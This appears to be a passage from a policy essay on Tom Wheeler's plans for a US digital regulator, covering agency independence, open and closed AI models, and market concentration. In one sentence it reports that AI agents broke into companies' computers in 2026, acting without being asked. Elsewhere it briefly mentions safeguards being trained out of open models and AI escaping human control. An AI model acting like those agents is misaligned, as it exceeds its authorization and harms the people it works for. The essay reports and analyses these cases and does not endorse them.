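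The comparison with the genome project doesn't help much. The project mostly paid university and research institute scientists to do work they already wanted to do, and few of them were turning down millions of dollars to join. Britain's AI Security Institute is a better example. It has hired senior researchers from leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, so a government can recruit some of these people if it tries hard enough.

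But the bill falls short of the effort Wheeler asks for. It ties the commissioners' salaries to the Securities and Exchange Commission's pay scale, which is higher than the normal federal one, but leaves most engineers on ordinary civil service terms. It also lets the commission recruit unpaid volunteers to look for violations.

### Would the big companies end up in charge?

Rozenshtein also worried about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the Senate in 2023 that government should license powerful AI models. Rozenshtein thought this was easy for Altman to say, since licenses would protect OpenAI and its largest competitors from newcomers.

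Wheeler agrees about licensing, and told Bharara that early licensing proposals "end up benefiting the big companies themselves". He said that nobody who came to him at the FCC ever asked for a favor. They always explained why what they wanted was in the public interest, even when that was very hard to see.

He made a similar point about a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that inspired the title of Wheeler's 2023 Harvard seminar. Pichai accepts that AI needs rules but calls it "too important not to regulate well". Wheeler praised the remark but said the trouble starts with the word "well". The companies had accepted regulation in principle, so the argument was now about its details, where their private interests would matter.

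None of this explains how his own agency would avoid capture. When Rozenshtein asked about that, Wheeler talked about the concentration of computing hardware and made fun of large companies that claim to worry about the small competitors they are trying to destroy. Platforms would hold a third of the seats on the Code Council, and at least half of those seats would go to the largest platforms or to associations that include them. The commissioners would have the final say and could not own shares in the companies they regulated. Still, companies would help draft the standards that applied to them, and they would usually know more about their products than anyone else involved.

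Rozenshtein also asked whether regulation would stifle innovation. Wheeler said chief executives used to tell him that the FCC's tight rules were stopping them from innovating and investing. He tried three times to write rules based on effects instead, and the executives then complained about regulatory uncertainty. He concluded that they really meant "we don't want any regulation at all."

He may well be right about those executives, but both complaints can be true. A detailed rule may block a better way of doing something, while a broad one makes it hard to know what is legal, particularly for a small company with few lawyers.

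Wheeler's own net neutrality rules included a broad standard of this kind, which banned internet providers from unreasonably interfering with what people did online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported net neutrality, warned that it was too vague. In December 2015 the FCC began asking whether carriers broke the rule when they let customers use some services without counting the data toward their limits. Its staff didn't publish their conclusions until January 2017, days before Wheeler left, and his successor withdrew them within a month.

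Some critics object to any digital regulator. *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency*, from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, says the bill would "grow the state" and regulate what people say online. The bill doesn't let commissioners ban lawful opinions, but it does let them require the largest platforms to report on how they spread harmful content and what they are doing about it. Wheeler would probably reply, as he said of Ofcom, that this regulates a company's process and leaves the speech alone, though that distinction depends a lot on who runs the agency.

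### One chance in a thousand

Michael Nelson, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the panel at the Brookings launch that he loved what they were doing, but he put the chance of ever seeing a comprehensive digital agency at one in a thousand. He blamed regulatory capture, companies that seek profit through favorable rules, and campaign finance.

Nelson had worked on telecommunications reform in the Clinton White House. In 1994 his team wrote a short bill that removed a lot of regulation. Agencies didn't want to lose power, and every part of the industry inserted language to hold back the others. Two years later Congress passed what he called a "monster bill" that contradicted itself, and the lawsuits went on for years. He asked how the senators would overcome resistance from people who like how the government regulates them now.

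When Welch said "I'm shocked," Wheeler finished the joke from *Casablanca*, "There's gambling going on here," and added nothing more. Welch then largely agreed with Nelson and blamed the Supreme Court for allowing unlimited political spending. Bennet pointed out that Congress had passed a huge climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, despite the same kind of opposition.

Bennet's example is weaker than it sounds. As he acknowledged, that law mostly handed out subsidies, and it passed with only Democratic votes. Democrats used a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass taxes and spending by a simple majority, but a bill to create a regulator would normally need 60 votes. Nelson's number was a guess, but nothing that has happened to the bill since then suggests it was too low.

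### Can the agency still be independent?

Wheeler's agency would have a lot of power over companies that shape public debate, so it matters whether a president could direct it. In September 2025 he told the Shorenstein Center's podcast that the FCC had been independent "until Donald Trump". He said that a Trump order of 15 February required White House approval for everything such agencies did. Trump signed the order on 18 February, and it is a little narrower than Wheeler said, requiring White House review of significant regulations. It also makes agencies follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law.

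Wheeler's main example was the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, had objected to one of Kimmel's monologues and said the matter could go the easy way or the hard way, which Wheeler compared to a mob boss's threat. Carr never made a formal decision that ABC could challenge in court. Even so, Wheeler said, the threat affected the network's negotiations with Kimmel over what he would say when he returned.

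Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reported in January that Carr wants the federal government to override state regulation of AI. In the same conversation, he reaffirmed that broadcasters are obligated to serve the public interest, the standard Wheeler accuses him of abusing.

The Supreme Court then settled most of the legal question in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), ruling six to three on 29 June that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that freeing officials from presidential oversight does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance" and often just makes them more obedient to Congress. On the same day, the court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new digital agency would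 lack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't limit the president's power to fire members of any commission that exercises executive power. Executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies, and Wheeler's agency would need at least some of these powers. The bill's section on commissioners gives them five-year terms but doesn't limit the president's power to fire them. The FCC's founding law doesn't either, as The Regulatory Review's *The Demise of Agency Independence and the FCC* points out, so the FCC's independence always depended heavily on custom. Under the bill, a president could fire both commissioners from the other party, and the remaining three would still be a quorum.

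The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to the ruling by requiring more members to be present for a decision, or more than a simple majority. If four of five commissioners had to agree, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. But a president could stop the agency from acting by leaving seats empty, and even a full commission would move more slowly. Wheeler wants an agency that is both fast and independent, but after the ruling Congress may have to give up some of one to get the other.

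Behavioral codes make this problem worse. In his Brookings interview about Carr, Wheeler cited Justice Antonin Scalia in warning that vague laws invite abuse. A code that specifies a result is usually less precise than a rule that specifies what to do, so it gives a politically directed agency more room to punish companies it dislikes. Levin (2026), in *The Particular Dangers of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC*, expects agencies to make more decisions informally and less openly after the ruling, which would also make abuse harder to challenge.

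An expert agency can work without legal independence. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose head the president has long been able to fire. By custom, politicians have mostly left its scientific decisions to specialists. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2024) even lists the FDA among the independent agencies that the new commission should resemble. But a new agency would start without such customs, and presidents now have less reason to respect them.

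Wheeler does not appear to have said publicly how his agency would work after the ruling. One part of the bill would depend less on the president, because it lets people harmed by a platform sue to enforce the law. If Congress wrote the duty of care into the statute, those people could rely on it even when the commissioners refused to act. But judges would then do much of the regulating, usually after the harm had occurred, which is what Wheeler wanted a new agency to avoid.

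## What does he say about AI's dangers, open models and the power of a few companies?

Wheeler thinks the greatest dangers of AI come from what people and companies do with it. In 2023 he worried that anybody could download and alter a powerful AI model. By 2026 he was more worried that a few companies would control the whole industry, and he wanted governments to force it open. He has only partly explained how those two positions fit together.

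### Two ways to lose control

Wheeler's policy follows from a claim he made in his 2019 book talks, that new technologies transform society through their secondary effects. At the *Techlash* launch, he agreed that officials should look at how foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products, work. But he thought officials also had to deal with the effects, which would keep changing.

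He explained this more fully to Frazier and colleagues in May 2024, when he said people have two fears about AI. One is that they will lose control of the algorithms, which will then do bad things. The other is that society will lose control of how humans use the algorithms.

That month Chuck Schumer and three other senators had published a roadmap for AI policy, which Wheeler thought dealt mostly with the first fear. He welcomed its bipartisanship and the $32 billion it recommended for AI research, but wanted the senators to pay more attention to AI's effects. This was a little unfair, since the roadmap had separate sections on jobs, elections, privacy and high-impact uses of AI. Its bigger weakness was that it mostly left Senate committees to consider writing laws later.

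Wheeler's main example of a secondary effect was the decline of the web. He cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which he remembered as a 25 percent fall in Google searches within two years. But Gartner had predicted that traditional searches on all search engines would fall by 25 percent by 2026. That drop almost certainly didn't happen. Google handles about nine in ten searches, and its chief executive said in February 2026 that people had used its search engine more in the previous quarter than ever before.

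Websites are losing visitors anyway, because Google now answers many questions itself. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15 percent when it didn't. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of questions that produce a summary. Still, Wheeler's worry about publishers has held up much better than the forecast he used to support it.

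AI's secondary effects are hard to predict. In the same interview, Wheeler called the metaverse one of AI's derivative effects and said policymakers needed to deal with it, but few people have taken up virtual worlds since.

His theory also suits older inventions better than AI. A printing press did nothing until somebody used it, but the AI agents that broke into companies' computers in 2026 did things nobody had asked them to do. Brookings' *Happy anniversary Alexander Graham Bell*, an essay for the telephone's 150th anniversary, touches on this difference when it describes AI as "programmable cognition" that generates decisions and, increasingly, actions. The essay then discusses which companies control the technology, the subject Wheeler has mostly focused on since late 2025.

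### Open models "in the wild"

At the *Techlash* launch, Cecilia Kang asked whether talk of bioweapons and existential threats was crowding out civil rights. Wheeler said that some of the material AI learns from is discriminatory, so biased results shouldn't surprise anyone. He then said that AI had "escaped into the wild" through open models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and that he considered this a national security danger too.

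His evidence was a Google memo that leaked in May 2023. In it, a Google engineer wrote that one person with a good laptop could now do in an evening the model training and experiments that used to take a major research organization. This work had become cheap largely because people could adapt a model that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had already built. Building a leading model from scratch still took a large company's resources.

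Wheeler told Preet Bharara on CAFE's podcast that open models wouldn't be as advanced as those from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. But Biden's order relied on those companies to test their models and build in safeguards, such as ones against helping with biological weapons. Wheeler asked how the government would ever reach "two guys and a dog in a garage in Estonia" who had their own model.

Wheeler's example is still a good one, even though Estonia is in the European Union and Europe's AI Act applies there. The two guys would probably escape the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

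At the launch he also quoted a Salesforce advertisement in which the actor Matthew McConaughey asks who the sheriff is if AI is the Wild West. Salesforce was promoting its own AI products, but Wheeler thought the sheriff should be the digital agency. An American agency would have no more authority in Estonia than Biden did, but it would have authority over Meta. The duty of care that Wheeler recommended to Bharara would cover people who create models as well as those who use them, so the agency could make an American company consider misuse before publishing a model. That would do little about models already online, or about the many that Chinese companies publish.

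In July 2024, Wheeler and Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, wrote in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* that open models made safety both more important and more difficult, since anyone with the right skills could alter them. They wanted enforceable safety standards for everyone, because otherwise some companies would cut corners and leave the public to deal with the consequences. Such standards would help with companies, but it is hard to see how they would stop someone from downloading a model and training away its safeguards.

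### From open internet to "Open Intelligence"

By the end of 2025, Wheeler was talking less about AI built in garages and more about the largest companies. At a Brookings panel in December, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), he said that a few dominant companies had already closed and centralized the internet, and that Congress had a "small window" to prevent the same thing in AI.

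Wheeler made the full argument in his Brussels speech five weeks later. He said the internet companies had once campaigned for open networks because they needed to reach customers without interference from telephone or cable companies. After they had grown, they built closed services on top of the open internet. Now, he said, they were using their power over data, computing and distribution to lead in AI, and seemed to be taking the same closed approach there.

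Wheeler next applied his theory of secondary effects to AI. He argued that its benefits will come from applications in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and education, and that these will spread quickly only if many developers can build them. He therefore called for a move from the open internet to "Open Intelligence", which means keeping a few companies from closing off what developers need. He named data, computing power and the models themselves as bottlenecks.

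He wants people and businesses to be able to move their data between companies, and he wants competitors to have shared access to it. This could conflict with his concern for privacy, since a rule that made Google share its data with competitors could spread people's personal information further. He didn't explain in Brussels how he would prevent this.

He said three companies controlled about two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. He also cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that companies will spend $5.2 trillion on AI data centers by 2030, and asked whether the point of this investment was innovation or "establishing the ultimate bottleneck". It could easily be both, since a company might build a data center because it needs a better model, and then find that smaller competitors can't afford to do the same.

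He complained that closed models take about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue, although open ones are cheaper and often about as good. He blamed lock-in. Developers connect their products to a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the model's owner controls, and switching to another model can be expensive. The published version of the speech, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), says that hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI changed how developers reached its GPT-3.5 model.

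### Where his figures come from

The two-thirds figure is less exact than it sounds. Broadband Breakfast reported that in December Wheeler gave it as a share of capacity in the United States, but in Brussels he gave it for the whole world. The speech links to a page of cloud statistics from AAG, a British IT company. Synergy, a market research firm, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about 63 percent in the autumn of 2025, but that figure measures spending and includes ordinary business computing as well as AI.

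For AI alone, Tech Policy Press' *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost It at Compute* gives a reported figure of more than 70 percent for four companies, the same three plus Oracle. So the industry seems about as concentrated as Wheeler says.

The bigger problem with the figures on closed models is that they cover only a small, atypical part of the market. They come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, which lets customers reach many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for running AI models. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that its customers are more willing than most to use open models, since the point of the service is to switch between models. Wheeler could reasonably reply that closed models probably have an even larger share elsewhere.

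But that also weakens his explanation. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, but from May to September 2025 they mostly chose closed ones, so lock-in can't be the main reason. They may have thought the closed models were better, trusted the companies more or not looked at the alternatives.

The usage figure is also out of date. In June 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that open models processed 69.1 percent of the text from OpenRouter's customers for which he could identify the kind of model used. We can't infer much from this about large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because open models are cheap, closed ones may still bring in most of the revenue. Still, such a fast change suggests that many developers were never as locked in as Wheeler thought.

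### What he learned from the 1996 Act

Wheeler developed his remedy in February 2026, when he led a Harvard Kennedy School seminar on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and published an article about it a week later. Before the act, the law treated telephone, cable and broadcasting as separate businesses. That became difficult once digital technology let cable companies carry phone calls and phone companies carry television. The act let these businesses enter each other's markets and directed the FCC to stop established companies from shutting out newcomers.

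Wheeler admires Congress for focusing on market power and not trying to predict the technology. But he admits that "scale won". Much of the old AT&T, the telephone monopoly that the government broke up, came back together through mergers, and a couple of companies ended up with most of the cable business. He concludes that competition policy requires constant vigilance.

The part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 closest to what Wheeler wants for AI had discouraging results. It made local phone companies lease pieces of their networks to competitors. The local companies fought the requirement in court for years, and the FCC dropped much of it after losing a major case in 2004. The two biggest challengers, AT&T and MCI, then sold themselves to local phone companies. A law that made Microsoft or Google share computing power with competitors would probably lead to similar lawsuits, and AI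 changes much faster than telephone networks did.

Under Wheeler's plan, an expert agency would first make sure that companies offered computing power, models and distribution on fair and equal terms. It could then deal with safety testing, civil rights and consumer protection. He insists on this order because "you cannot audit, govern, or hold accountable systems you cannot see, test, or access".

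That is true, but a regulator can inspect a company's systems without making the company open them to competitors. Bank examiners read private records that banks don't have to share with each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested closed models before their release. Congress could require safety tests now and leave the market as it is, so it doesn't need to wait for the first step.

He also thinks that models are starting to become a commodity, as competition and open models push down prices. This is hard to reconcile with the Brussels speech, which described closed models as a bottleneck that kept costs high. His answer is that power is moving from models to applications. When long-distance calls became a commodity, AT&T entered the local market. He expects AI companies to do something similar by taking over applications, where they can make customers dependent on them.

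In May he proposed a rule against this with Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increasingly compete with the developers who depend on their models. They would ban these companies from using "unjust discrimination" in price, speed or quality to hold back a competitor. The idea is close to net neutrality, and the wording resembles the 1934 Communications Act's ban on "unjust or unreasonable discrimination". Wheeler calls that law outdated, but he still seems to find at least this part of it useful.

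A case from June 2025 shows both why he wants the rule and why it would be hard to apply. After reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, Anthropic abruptly cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf's customers suffered whatever the reason, but a regulator would have to decide whether a company must supply a product that its main competitor is about to own, and whether the shortage was real.

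Two of the three companies in the article also don't fit Wheeler's account of AI's origins very well. In February he wrote that the online platforms' business model had required AI and "their monopoly profits financed it". That describes Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which never ran a search engine or a social network. Both have, however, taken a lot of money and computing power from companies that did.

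### Is openness the danger or the remedy?

Wheeler warned about open models in 2023, and in 2026 complained that they had too little of the market. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "open" has two meanings. Anyone can copy an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Open Intelligence would mostly require companies to offer access on fair terms. OpenAI could treat every developer equally and still keep its weights on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer who is trying to design a weapon.

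In Brussels, however, Wheeler also treated the dominance of closed models as a problem in itself. If his policies helped open models improve and spread, the people in the garage would have better models too. Wheeler cited the Google memo as a warning, but its main point was that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors. In Brussels, he complained that computing power was becoming one.

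Wheeler addressed the tension in only half a sentence of his February article. He wrote that fair access would be "subject to national security and safety protections", but didn't explain what those would be or who would decide. Who decides matters because a company could use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor. Wheeler also didn't say whether the protections could ever stop a company from publishing its weights.

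Open weights are the hardest case for his plan, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A regulator would have to check that the model is safe before its release, but Wheeler insists that openness come before safety.

### Existential risk and the rules of autumn 2026

In Brussels, Wheeler said that "a small handful of individuals" were making decisions with potentially existential consequences and that nobody was properly overseeing them. He treated the risk mainly as a question of who is in charge. Somebody who fears that AI will escape human control could instead prefer fewer developers, since the government can watch three companies more easily than thirty. More competitors would also mean more pressure to skip safety tests. Wheeler and Levin's common standards are meant to prevent that, but Congress hasn't passed any.

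Wheeler discussed existential risk with Darrell West and Bill Galston on TechTank in September 2026. Brookings describes the episode in one line as a discussion of current proposals to address AI safety concerns, without giving Wheeler's or Galston's view of the risk or mentioning any disagreement between them.

His articles from that autumn are mostly about who should write the rules. In September, Wheeler reviewed efforts to regulate the most advanced AI and argued that its developers had to make decisions with the public interest in mind. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the White House accord of late September let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He was applying his earlier complaint about the Gilded Age to AI safety.

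In November, Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if investors lose confidence, a crash like those in the railroad industry could let the dominant companies absorb their competitors unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. The banker J. P. Morgan and others combined many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. Regulators who waited for an AI crash might find such mergers hard to stop, because American antitrust law can allow a company to buy a failing competitor that has no other realistic buyer.
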